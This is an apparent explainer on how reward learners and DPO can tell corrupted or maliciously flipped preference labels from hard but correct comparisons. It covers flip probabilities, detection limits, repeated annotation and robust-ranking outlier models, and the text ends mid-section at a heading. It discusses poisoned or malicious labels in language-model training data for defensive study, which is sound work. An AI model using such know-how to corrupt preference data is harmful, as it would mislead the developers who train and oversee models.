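# When a reward learner can tell corrupted preference labels from hard but correct comparisons

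## Comparisons, margins and the ways a label can mislead

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and label the better one, and the reward model learns scores that fit these labels. A prompt, its two responses and the label make up a comparison.

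Annotators often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI annotators. Many developers therefore clean their data before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods, most of which identify suspect comparisons and then delete them or reverse their labels. But a correctly labeled comparison can also look suspect, because the two responses are almost equally good or differ in a way that few readers notice. Deleting such comparisons discards correct labels, possibly the most informative ones.

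### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response has a true reward, and that the better response wins with a probability that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Write d for that difference, the true margin. Then

P(the better response wins) = σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here σ is the logistic function. At d = 0, each response is chosen half the time. The better response is chosen 73% of the time at d = 1, 95% at d = 3 and 99.3% at d = 5. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rewards are meaningful.

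The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build the learner. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score. For each comparison they compute both scores and subtract:

m = score of the reported winner − score of the reported loser.

This is the fitted margin, m. Training then lowers the average logistic loss, −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is 0.05 for a comparison with m = 3, 0.69 for m = 0, and 3.05 for m = −3.

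The slope of this loss with respect to the fitted margin m has magnitude σ(−m), which is 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.95 at m = −3. Labels that contradict the learner's current predictions therefore have the most influence on training. This is useful when the data are sound, because training concentrates on the learner's mistakes, but it gives a grossly wrong label the same strong influence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the language model that would maximise a given reward without drifting too far from a frozen reference copy. They solve for the reward and get

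reward = β log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the reference copy, and β sets how strongly training resists drift. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards. The fitted margin in DPO is therefore

m = β [log(π / π_ref) for the reported winner − log(π / π_ref) for the reported loser].

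Suppose that in DPO β is 0.1 and training has made the reported winner 20 times as likely as before while leaving the loser's probability unchanged. The margin m is then 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. As in reward models, the loss is −log σ(m) and its gradient contains the weight σ(−m), so what holds for fitted margins there mostly holds for DPO too.

### True margin and fitted margin

The two margins are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty of finding bad labels comes from the gap between them. The true margin, d, depends on the pair of responses and not on the reported label, and its size measures how clear the comparison is. The fitted margin, m, depends on both the learner and the label. It is positive when the learner agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. For a perfect learner, m equals d if the label names the better response and −d if it names the worse one.

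Real reward learners are imperfect, and they are trained partly on the labels under suspicion. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the effect by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average fitted margin of DeBERTa, a small model, while the larger Gemma-2-2B took about 33%. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A margin fitted to badly corrupted data is therefore smaller than it should be and partly reflects response length.

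In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat each label as clean, flipped or tied according to the fitted margin. These states describe which training step the current model supports, and the researchers warn against treating them as a ground-truth audit of the data.

### Five cases

Two pairs of responses show how labels can be right or wrong. In the first, the prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the responses are "100 °C" and "50 °C". We assume the true margin is 5. In the second, the prompt asks for a thank-you note, and the responses are two nearly identical drafts, X and Y. X is slightly better, with a true margin of 0.2.

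| Case | What happens | Fitted margin of a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | The annotator reads both answers and picks 100 °C | +5 |
| Close and correct | The annotator weighs the two notes and picks X | +0.2 |
| Close and honestly wrong | The annotator weighs the two notes and picks Y | −0.2 |
| Clear and corrupted | The annotator clicks the left-hand answer without reading, and it is 50 °C | −5 |
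| Close and corrupted | The annotator picks X, and a software fault reverses the label | −0.2 |

An honest error is one that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It happens 45% of the time on the thank-you notes but would happen only about once in 150 comparisons on the boiling point. Because such errors are rare on clear comparisons, "clear and honestly wrong" has no row, although a large dataset will contain some. A corrupted label comes from something outside the model, such as carelessness, bias or malice.

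When a comparison is close, an honest mistake and a corrupted label can leave the same record, with the same prompt, the same two notes and Y reported as the winner. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no method can reliably tell such labels apart when it has only one label per comparison. Corruption can even correct an honest mistake in a close comparison, as the software fault would have done if the annotator had picked Y.

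How common is each case in real data? Wang and colleagues looked for an answer in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in shuffled order and averaged the ten fitted margins for each pair. Three of their examples span the range:

- A user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The label prefers "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean fitted margin is −5.86, and the label is very likely wrong.
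- A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. Both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. The mean is 0.0027.
- A user asks for a singer's home address. The label prefers a refusal to a response that supplies one. The mean is 9.16.

About 25% of all the pairs had a negative mean, but this isn't necessarily the share of corrupted labels. Suppose a dataset has no corruption and every pair has a true margin of 1.1. Annotators would then pick the worse response 25% of the time, a perfect learner would contradict 25% of the labels, and two independent annotators would agree on about 63% of pairs. Wang and colleagues report nearly the same figures. Real margins vary, so this doesn't show that HH-RLHF is free of corruption, but neither the disagreement nor the count of negative margins is enough to establish that it contains any.

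The size of a negative margin is better evidence than its sign alone. Taken at face value, a margin of −5.86 puts the odds against an honest error at about 350 to 1. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons, it agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 with the highest fitted margins, 54% of those near zero, and still 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

### Two kinds of hardness

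The thank-you notes are hard to judge because they are nearly equal. Other comparisons are hard although the responses differ a great deal. One program may contain a security hole that the other lacks, in a line that most readers skip. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, names the two kinds "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and models the difference with an attention multiplier:

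log-odds of choosing the better response = default tilt + attention × true margin.

The default tilt represents habits such as favouring the first response shown. If the tilt is zero and the two programs have a true margin of 4, an annotator with full attention (a multiplier of 1) picks the safe program 98% of the time. With a multiplier of 0.05, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and the annotator picks the safe program 55% of the time, the same rate as for the two thank-you notes. A Bradley-Terry learner infers a small difference in reward from both comparisons. Xing argues that this is dangerous because subtly misleading answers have hidden flaws that make them hard to judge.

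Xing argues that a single reward scale does not fully capture preferences, citing votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. If Bradley-Terry held, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A would sum to zero. The sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but differences in taste among visitors could too.

An annotator can also see a feature that the learner misses. Suppose a security expert labels the two programs correctly, but the training data contain few such security holes and the learner has mostly learned that longer programs win. If the unsafe program is longer, the fitted margin may be −2. The learner then cannot distinguish this hard but correct comparison from a clear comparison with a corrupted label.

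In the opposite case, a tired annotator misses the hole and picks the unsafe program. This error is far more likely than the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a true margin of 4, so the label counts as corrupted. That strains the definitions a little, because the annotator may have acted in good faith.

### Sparse outliers and the errors of a detector

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before reward models. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, study ordinary regression data in which a few measurements are badly off. They give every observation its own extra parameter, which shifts the predicted value for that observation alone. Without a further restriction, these parameters could fit all the data exactly and leave nothing to estimate the regression from. They therefore assume sparsity, meaning that nearly all the extra parameters are zero,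 and the few non-zero ones identify the outliers.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, carry the idea over to preferences with a method called R3M. They write the probability of the reported label as

σ(true reward of the reported winner − true reward of the reported loser + δ),

where the outlier variable δ is zero for most comparisons. In the boiling-point example, the report that 50 °C won has a true reward difference of −5 and would almost never occur. A δ of 8 raises the sum to 3 and the probability to 95%. Bukharin and colleagues have in mind annotators who are biased, untrained or malicious. One of their examples is an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot that finishes quickly at the risk of damaging property.

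Luo and colleagues point out that one can reverse every preference in the learner, treat every label as flipped, and still fit the data exactly as well. Only the sparsity assumption, that most labels are correct, rules out this reversed solution.

Judging a detector requires counting its mistakes. The ten comparisons below are invented. The detector flags a comparison whenever its fitted margin is negative.

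| No. | Case | True margin | Fitted margin | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear and correct | 4.0 | +3.1 | |
| 2 | Clear and correct | 3.5 | +2.6 | |
| 3 | Clear and corrupted | 4.5 | −2.2 | yes |
| 4 | Clear and correct | 3.0 | +2.0 | |
| 5 | Clear and correct | 2.5 | −0.4 | yes |
| 6 | Clear and correct | 5.0 | +3.8 | |
| 7 | Clear and corrupted | 3.0 | +0.6 | |
| 8 | Close and correct | 0.2 | +0.3 | |
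| 9 | Close and honestly wrong | 0.3 | −0.2 | yes |
| 10 | Close and corrupted | 0.4 | +0.1 | |

The detector flags one of the three corrupted labels (3, 7 and 10), so its detection rate is 1/3. It also flags two of the seven clean comparisons (5 and 9), an error called swamping, at a rate of 29%. Comparison 9 counts as clean here because its label is wrong but was not corrupted. Precision, the share of flagged labels that are corrupted, is 1/3.

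Suppose that the corrupted labels in comparisons 3 and 7 both favour a longer, worse response. The learner has learned from them to reward length, enough to make the fitted margin of comparison 7 positive, which masks its corrupted label. The same reward for length causes the swamping of comparison 5, where the shorter response rightly won. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates both effects in ordinary regression, where contaminated cases pull the fitted line towards themselves and make regular observations look anomalous. Comparison 10 is missed for a different reason, which is that the two responses are so close that even a perfect learner would give the pair a fitted margin of only −0.4. She and Owen's masking rate still counts this miss, because it includes every missed outlier.

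Exact recovery means flagging every corrupted label and no clean one, and no cut-off achieves it here. To catch comparison 7, the detector must flag everything up to +0.6, which also flags comparison 8 and raises swamping to 43%. A better learner would help with comparisons 5 and 7, but only a limited amount. She and Owen note that good and outlying observations can overlap even when the true regression coefficients are known.

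Statisticians consider masking, where an outlier goes undetected, worse than swamping, where a good observation is flagged as an outlier. A missed outlier can distort the whole fit, while losing a good observation usually only makes the estimate somewhat less efficient. This ranking is less certain for preference data, because the swamped comparison may be one of the few that reveal a security hole.

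Luo and colleagues' method detected flipped labels much better in simulation than in a test with a language model. In the simulation, they flipped only comparisons whose true margin was at least 3.5, and the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean comparisons. They then flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the data. The method caught 30% to 31% of these flips and flagged 11% to 13% of the other labels. The second test is harder because random flips also affect comparisons with small margins. Some of the labels counted as clean were probably wrong before the experiment began, so the 11% to 13% figure is somewhat uncertain.

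Which of the five cases can a learner tell apart, with what data and under what assumptions? The data might include one label per comparison or several from independent annotators. The assumptions might be about how many labels are corrupted, how large the true margins are, or how well the learner's scores can represent the true reward.

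## What one label or several labels can reveal about corruption

Corrupted labels are easiest to detect when the learner already knows the true reward. The learner can then compute every margin exactly, corrupted labels can't distort its scores, and only the flips are unknown. If it can't tell two cases apart even then, neither can a learner that has to estimate the reward from the labels.

### The probability that a label is a flip

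Suppose an annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the label then flips with probability e, the flip rate. Let x be the true reward of the reported winner minus that of the reported loser, which is the margin a perfect learner would fit.

If the label is not a flip, the annotator chose the reported winner, which has probability σ(x). If it is a flip, the annotator chose the other response, which has probability σ(−x). Bayes' rule gives

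P(flip | label) = e σ(−x) / [e σ(−x) + (1 − e) σ(x)].

Because σ(x) / σ(−x) = exp(x), this simplifies to

P(flip | label) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e) exp(x)).

The log-odds of a flip are therefore log(e/(1 − e)) − x. They equal the log-odds of the flip rate e when x = 0, and rise by one for each unit by which the label contradicts the true reward.

At a flip rate of 10%, the probability that a label is a flip is 0.15 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at x = −2.2 and 0.86 at x = −4. A label that prefers 50 °C as the boiling point of water (x = −5) has a 94% chance of being a flip, while one that prefers the slightly worse thank-you note (x = −0.2) has a 12% chance, barely above the 10% flip rate.

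Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons with a true margin of 0.5 have their labels flipped. Annotators make about 340 honest errors on the other 900. About 62 of the flips turn a correct choice into a wrong label, and the other 38 turn an honest error into a correct label. A detector that flags every wrong label would therefore flag about 62 flips and 340 honest errors. With a true margin of 4, it would flag about 98 flips and only 16 honest errors.

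The learner in this example knows that all 402 flagged labels name the worse response, but it still matters which are flips, because the learner uses honest errors to recognize a close call. Luo and colleagues point out that clear comparisons show which responses are better, while only close calls carry information about the scale of the rewards. If the learner deleted all 402 wrong labels, the remaining 598 would be unanimous, and nothing in them would suggest a margin of 0.5 rather than 5.

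A label is more likely than not to be flipped when the margin x is below −4.6 if the flip rate e is 1%, below −2.2 if it is 10%, and below −0.85 if it is 30%. No single cut-off therefore suits every dataset, and flagging every negative margin is right only when half of all labels are flipped. If corruption is concentrated in one type of comparison, e has to be the flip rate for that type.

In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues compute a score with a similar logistic shape, but they first centre and rescale the fitted margins. The score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.86 for "flipped" doesn't mean that 86% of labels with that score are flips.

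A learner that knows the flip rate e can also train without deciding which labels are corrupted, by using the probability of the reported label with flips included, (1 − e) σ(x) + e σ(−x). With e = 0.1, the magnitude of the loss's slope at x = −4 is 0.12, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary logistic loss. At x = −0.5 it falls only from 0.62 to 0.47. Labels that strongly contradict the learner's predictions therefore lose far more of their influence than labels that mildly contradict them.

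### The smallest possible error from one label

How well can any detector do with one label? Luo and colleagues answer this for a comparison that is equally likely to be clean or flipped. The smallest possible probability of a wrong decision is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

A clean label names the better response with probability σ(d), and a flipped label does so with probability σ(−d). The detector must decide whether the label it sees is clean or flipped. At even prior odds, each of the two possible labels contributes an error equal to half its probability under the explanation the detector rejects. The detector minimizes this error by rejecting the explanation that makes the label less likely, and under that explanation either label has probability σ(−d). The total error is therefore ½σ(−d) + ½σ(−d) = σ(−d), which is the formula above.

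Even prior odds are a convenient benchmark, but few datasets have a flip rate of 50%, so the last two columns below apply the same reasoning to a rate of 10%.

| True margin | Minimum error, even prior odds | Chance that a wrong label is a flip, 10% flip rate | Minimum error, 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 86% | 1.8% |

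At a 10% flip rate, the detector with the fewest total errors flags nothing on comparisons with a true margin below 2.2, because flagging wrong labels there would add more errors than it removed. The three entries of 10% are in this range, where the detector misses every flip.

One may still want to flag labels at a lower probability of a flip if missing a flip does more harm than flagging a clean label. If a miss does three times as much harm, the best detector flags whenever the probability of a flip exceeds 25%, which at this flip rate means x below −1.1. This lower threshold catches more flips but also flags more clean labels (swamping), and it doesn't make the label any more informative.

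### Recovering every flip

Exact recovery requires a correct decision on all n comparisons. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible when every true margin |d| is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero. The chance of an error on each comparison is at most exp(−|d|), which is then at most 1/n^(1+ε). The chance of any error is at most the sum of these n chances, which is at most 1/n^ε and shrinks to zero as n grows.

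They also prove a converse, again with even prior odds and independent flips. Suppose a constant share c of the comparisons has true margins no larger than some fixed M. Each of these has an error probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(M)). Because the comparisons are independent, the best joint guess consists of the best separate guesses, and it is entirely right with probability at most

(1 − 1/(1 + exp(M)))^(cn).

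The probability of exact recovery goes to zero as n grows. The same argument applies to a 10% flip rate, using the smaller of 10% and 1/(1 + exp(M)) as the error probability.

The language-model test by Luo and colleagues used 19,852 comparisons, so n = 20,000 is a realistic size. At a margin of log n, or about 9.9, annotators make an honest error about once in 20,000 comparisons. A detector would then make one mistake on average in the whole dataset, and exact recovery would fail 63% of the time. With ε = 0.5, the required margin rises to 14.9 and the chance of failure falls below 1%, but annotators would have to make only one honest error in 2.8 million comparisons. Some simple factual questions may be that clear, but judgments about which of two essays is better surely are not.

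Even a small group of close comparisons makes it very unlikely that every comparison will be classified correctly. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons have a true margin of 4 and the rest are perfectly clear. At even odds, the chance of classifying all 20,000 correctly is about 1 in 76 million.

A detector can be useful without achieving exact recovery. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, their detector caught 70% of flipped labels when the flips were least clear and 98% when they were clearest, while its precision rose from 83% to 94%. The limit therefore applies mainly to close comparisons.

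### Several labels for the same comparison

Most developers would first respond to a doubtful label by asking more people. Whether this helps depends on how the corruption works. If the learner knows the true margin and each label is flipped independently, nine more opinions on the thank-you notes don't change the probability that the doubtful label was flipped, which stays at 12%.

More labels help when one fault reverses every label on a comparison, such as software swapping the two responses. They also help in the usual case where the learner doesn't know which response is better. In both cases, the learner must choose between two explanations using k independent labels, each of which favors response A with probability σ(d) under one explanation and σ(−d) under the other.

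Let P and Q be the probabilities of a given sequence of k labels under the two explanations. At even prior odds, the smallest possible error is half the sum of min(P, Q) over all sequences. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so the error is at most half the sum of √(PQ). Because the labels are independent, that sum is a product of k equal factors, each of them

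2√(σ(d) σ(−d)) = sech(d/2),

where sech is one divided by the hyperbolic cosine. This gives the Chernoff bound:

error ≤ ½ sech(d/2)^k.

*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) shows that no method can achieve a faster exponential rate as the number of labels grows, and that a simple majority vote achieves this rate when all annotators are equally accurate. The table compares the exact error of a majority vote, calculated from the binomial distribution, with the bound for a target error of 1%.

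| True margin | One label names the better response | Labels needed, Chernoff bound | Labels needed, exact | Exact error with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 33 | 23 | 0.87% |
| 2 | 88% | 10 | 7 | 0.52% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 3 | 0.10% |

The exact label counts are odd numbers because an even number of votes can tie, and breaking ties with a coin gives the same error as one vote fewer. The bound somewhat overstates how many labels are needed, but it shows the right pattern: three labels are enough for a clear comparison, and the number needed grows without limit as the comparison gets closer. For the thank-you notes, with a margin of 0.2, the bound gives 784 labels and a normal approximation gives about 540.

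Getting every comparison right takes even more labels. According to Gao and colleagues' asymptotic formula, the number of labels per comparison must exceed log n divided by log cosh(d/2), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the margin. For 20,000 comparisons, this is about 82 labels each at a margin of 1, 23 at a margin of 2, and 7 or 8 at a margin of 4.

Annotators differ in accuracy, so counting their votes equally wastes information. The best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. One annotator who is right 95% of the time outweighs seven who are right 60% of the time. A malicious annotator who is right only 5% of the time gets a large negative weight, and is as useful as one who is right 95% of the time if the learner knows which annotator it is. Annotators who click at random have p = ½ and a weight of zero.

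Collecting repeated labels is also the only direct way to measure partial reliability. For example, labels might match the true preference 70% of the time on one comparison and 90% on another. Luo and colleagues note that one label is a single draw, so it cannot determine these rates without repeated annotation or further assumptions.

### What more labels cannot separate

All of these calculations assume that annotators err independently. If everyone who judges a pair instead shares a bias b, each chooses the better response with probability σ(d + b). With enough labels, the learner can estimate d + b to any precision, but it cannot determine how much of the sum is d and how much is b.

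In the earlier example of two programs, one of which has a security hole, the safe program is better by 4 but shorter. If annotators share a preference for longer programs that shifts the comparison by −5, the sum is −1, and 73% of annotators choose the unsafe program. From a thousand labels, the learner would estimate with high confidence that the unsafe program is better by 1, and no label would look like an outlier.

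Differences in noise raise the same problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the amount of randomness vary between prompts and shows that choices depend only on the reward difference divided by the noise scale. A difference of 4 with a noise scale of 4 gives the same 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward response as a difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1. Limited attention, which Xing models, has the same effect.

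*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) offers some evidence of how common shared biases are in practice. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two crowd workers and two domain experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On 2,885 of them, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

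With two people per group, these reversals could be due to chance rather than to biases that each group shares. If the true margin were 1.5 on every pair, even identical groups would reach opposite unanimous verdicts on about 9% of the pairs where neither group tied. Larger panels could settle the question, because with nine people in each group the same margin would produce opposite majorities on less than 3% of pairs.

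Jha also found that the groups' majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of comparisons between widely separated ones. If disagreement came mostly from close calls, it should have been lower for the widely separated models, though a model's average quality is a weak guide to any particular pair of responses.

An even split among annotators can have several meanings. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the average preference. They show that two changes to the questions recover the rest: asking the same annotator twice and allowing an answer such as "tie". Each row below describes annotators who split 50 to 50.

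| What annotators are like | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Share answering "tie" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a preference that changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All see a tie and guess when forced | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Without the extra questions, the three groups produce identical data no matter how many people answer. Similarly, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no estimator in a broad standard class can consistently estimate how much the reward difference varies between annotators.

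Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on synthetic comparisons with 512 anonymous labels each. With those labels alone, the method sorted the comparisons by type little better than guessing. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a tie option made the sorting reliable. Developers are unlikely to collect that many labels per comparison, but they can average the same quantities over a large group of comparisons.

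Asking an annotator to label the same comparison twice does not identify corruption. An annotator who always favours the longer response will give the same answer both times, and so will one with an unusual but sincere taste.

### How many labels identify the error rates

So far the learner has had access to the reward or at least the size of the margin. Researchers who study label noise in classification usually assume access to neither, and try to infer the error rates from the labels alone. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example of why one label per item is too few. Suppose annotators would label an item positive 70% of the time. The true label could be positive for certain, with annotators wrong 30% of the time. Or it could be positive with probability 70%, with annotators wrong on 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives. Both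 explanations predict 70% positive labels.

Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient, provided the labels carry some information about the truth. Using a different argument, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that C classes require 2C − 1 labels per item, which is three for a choice between two responses. Intuitively, two classes require three labels because there are three unknowns, which are the share of positives and an error rate for each class. With k labels per item, the frequencies of the possible positive vote counts give k independent equations, so three labels give as many equations as unknowns. One must still assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, to rule out the solution in which the two classes are swapped.

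The three labels here serve a different purpose from the 23 in the earlier table. Three labels per item are enough to identify the error rates if the learner knows how often each pattern of votes occurs, which in practice takes many items with the same error rates. They do not reliably show which label is correct for each item, since at a margin of 1 a majority of three is still wrong 18% of the time.

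Nor do the error rates distinguish honest errors from flips. If flips strike each label independently at rate e, the share of labels for the better response minus the share for the worse one is

(1 − 2e) tanh(d/2).

A true margin of 2 with 20% of labels flipped gives a value of about 0.46, almost the same as a true margin of 1 with no flips. Even with unlimited labels on that pair, a learner could not distinguish the two cases.

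A reward learner can estimate the flip rate from very clear comparisons, where tanh(d/2) is close to 1 and the share of wrong labels is therefore close to the flip rate. Classification researchers use the term "anchor points" for items whose true label is certain. The boiling-point question could serve as one, but only if corruption is as common on easy factual questions as elsewhere.

Sets of three responses also help, because Bradley-Terry margins add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. With 10% of labels flipped, the observed log-odds for these pairs are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The first two sum to 2.83 rather than 2.05, and this mismatch reveals the flips if nothing else disturbs the sums. Uneven attention and differences in taste can also disturb them, as in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed.

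Both groups also suggest borrowing labels from similar items when each item has only one. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that over 99% of items shared their true label with their two nearest neighbours when the measure of similarity came from clean data, and close to 80% when it came from noisy data. This approach is likely to fail on hard comparisons. A pair of programs that differ by a single unsafe line may look almost the same as many pairs without such a line, and the labels of those pairs could then outvote a correct one. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that methods that trust only labels with a small loss may leave out informative examples near the boundary between classes.

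### How clear real comparisons are

Annotator agreement gives a rough idea of the margins in actual datasets. If every pair had the same true margin d and no label were corrupted, two independent annotators would agree with probability

a = σ(d)² + σ(−d)² = (1 + tanh²(d/2)) / 2.

Solving for the margin gives d = 2 artanh √(2a − 1).

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each labeled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged the same responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The table also includes the two older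 agreement figures that Wang and colleagues cite.

| Who is compared | Agreement | Margin with no flips | Margin with 10% flips | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| OpenAI annotators | 73% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 16% |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 17% |
| Same person, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 29% |
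| Same person, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 1.7 | 2.6 | 15% |

The last column limits independent flips because they would cause disagreement even on perfectly clear pairs. It does not limit a bias that all annotators share. The figures for repeated judgments are also quite uncertain, since only 29 judgments began as "slightly better" and a 95% interval for their agreement runs from about 41% to 74%.

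Even with 10% flips, none of these margins exceeds 2.6, far below the 9.9 that exact recovery needs. But real margins vary from pair to pair, and a single equivalent margin doesn't capture that variation. Agreement of 71.4% could also come from a dataset in which 43% of pairs are perfectly clear and 57% are exact ties. A detector would find every flip among the clear pairs and none among the ties.

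The same ambiguity affects how one judges a trained model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. This ceiling is right for matching one annotator's label if every pair is either perfectly clear or an exact tie. But if all pairs have a margin of 1.6, a model that always picks the better response would match 83% of labels, and the paper's model, with an accuracy of 65.7%, would have much more room for improvement.

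When annotators can answer "tie", their labels show how much disagreement comes from close calls. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of the disagreements one person chose a tie while the other picked a side. When both people picked a side they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) Ties also explain how the two experts in MultiPref could disagree on 50.1% of comparisons, as Jha found. With only two possible answers, independent annotators drawn from the same group would disagree at most half the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted about 39% of pairs as divergent in a dataset with four annotators per pair.

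Agreement also depends on the instructions. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75% after annotators were told to look for omissions and concentrate on major errors. Some disagreements that seem to come from close comparisons therefore come from unclear instructions.

Published agreement can be much higher than the agreement among the original labels. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated responses, the developers collected up to five annotations per item and kept the three that agreed most. They excluded about half of all annotations, and the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Any five yes-or-no labels include at least three that match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if the labels were random. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for its 40,476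 comparisons, but that figure is weak evidence that the pairs are clear unless one also knows which labels the developers removed.

Many reward learners are trained on only one label per comparison. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one of them, picked at random, to imitate typical RLHF data. With only one label, any evidence that it was flipped has to come from other comparisons, which are connected to this one only through the shared reward model.

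## When sparse recovery finds the wrong comparisons exactly

Other comparisons of the same items can expose a corrupted label. If judges rank 16 videos by comparing them in pairs, each video appears in many comparisons, so a label that puts the worst video above the best one conflicts with many others. For data like these, statisticians have worked out when a learner can flag every corrupted comparison and no clean one. This depends on how large the errors are and which pairs the judges compared.

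### One outlier variable per comparison

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, study n items and N comparisons. (Here n counts the items, not the comparisons.) For each comparison, a judge reports how strongly they prefer one item to the other. The report can be any number, or just +1 or −1. The model is

Y = Xθ + γ + ε.

Y lists the reports, and θ contains one score per item. Each row of X has a +1 for one item in the comparison and a −1 for the other, so Xθ lists the score difference for each comparison. The noise ε is small and averages zero. The outlier variables γ are zero for most comparisons and large for a few. R3M puts the same kind of variable inside the logistic function, while here it is added directly to the report.

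The method chooses the scores and outlier variables that minimise

½ ‖Y − Xθ − γ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of γ).

This is a form of the LASSO, a regression method whose penalty sets many variables to exactly zero. A larger λ penalizes outliers more heavily, so the method flags fewer comparisons.

It also turns out to be an old method in a new form. Fix the scores and let r be the residual of one comparison, meaning its report minus the difference in scores. The best outlier variable is zero if |r| is at most λ, and otherwise it is r moved towards zero by λ. Substituting this value back gives the cost of the comparison:

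- r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ.

This is the robust loss that the statistician Peter Huber proposed decades earlier, which grows quadratically for small residuals and linearly for large ones. With λ = 1, a residual of 3 costs 2.5 instead of the 4.5 it would cost in least squares, and its outlier variable is 2. The flagged comparisons are exactly those whose residuals exceed λ in the final fit. (Moving each outlier variable towards zero also biases the fit, which nonconvex penalties are designed to avoid.)

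Choosing λ is difficult. The usual approach, cross-validation, fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, but the fitted part contains no information about the outlier variables of the comparisons left out. Xu and colleagues (2014) therefore recommend lowering λ gradually from a very high value and recording the order in which the outlier variables become non-zero, with the comparisons whose variables do so earliest being the most suspect.

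### Looking for outliers only in cycles

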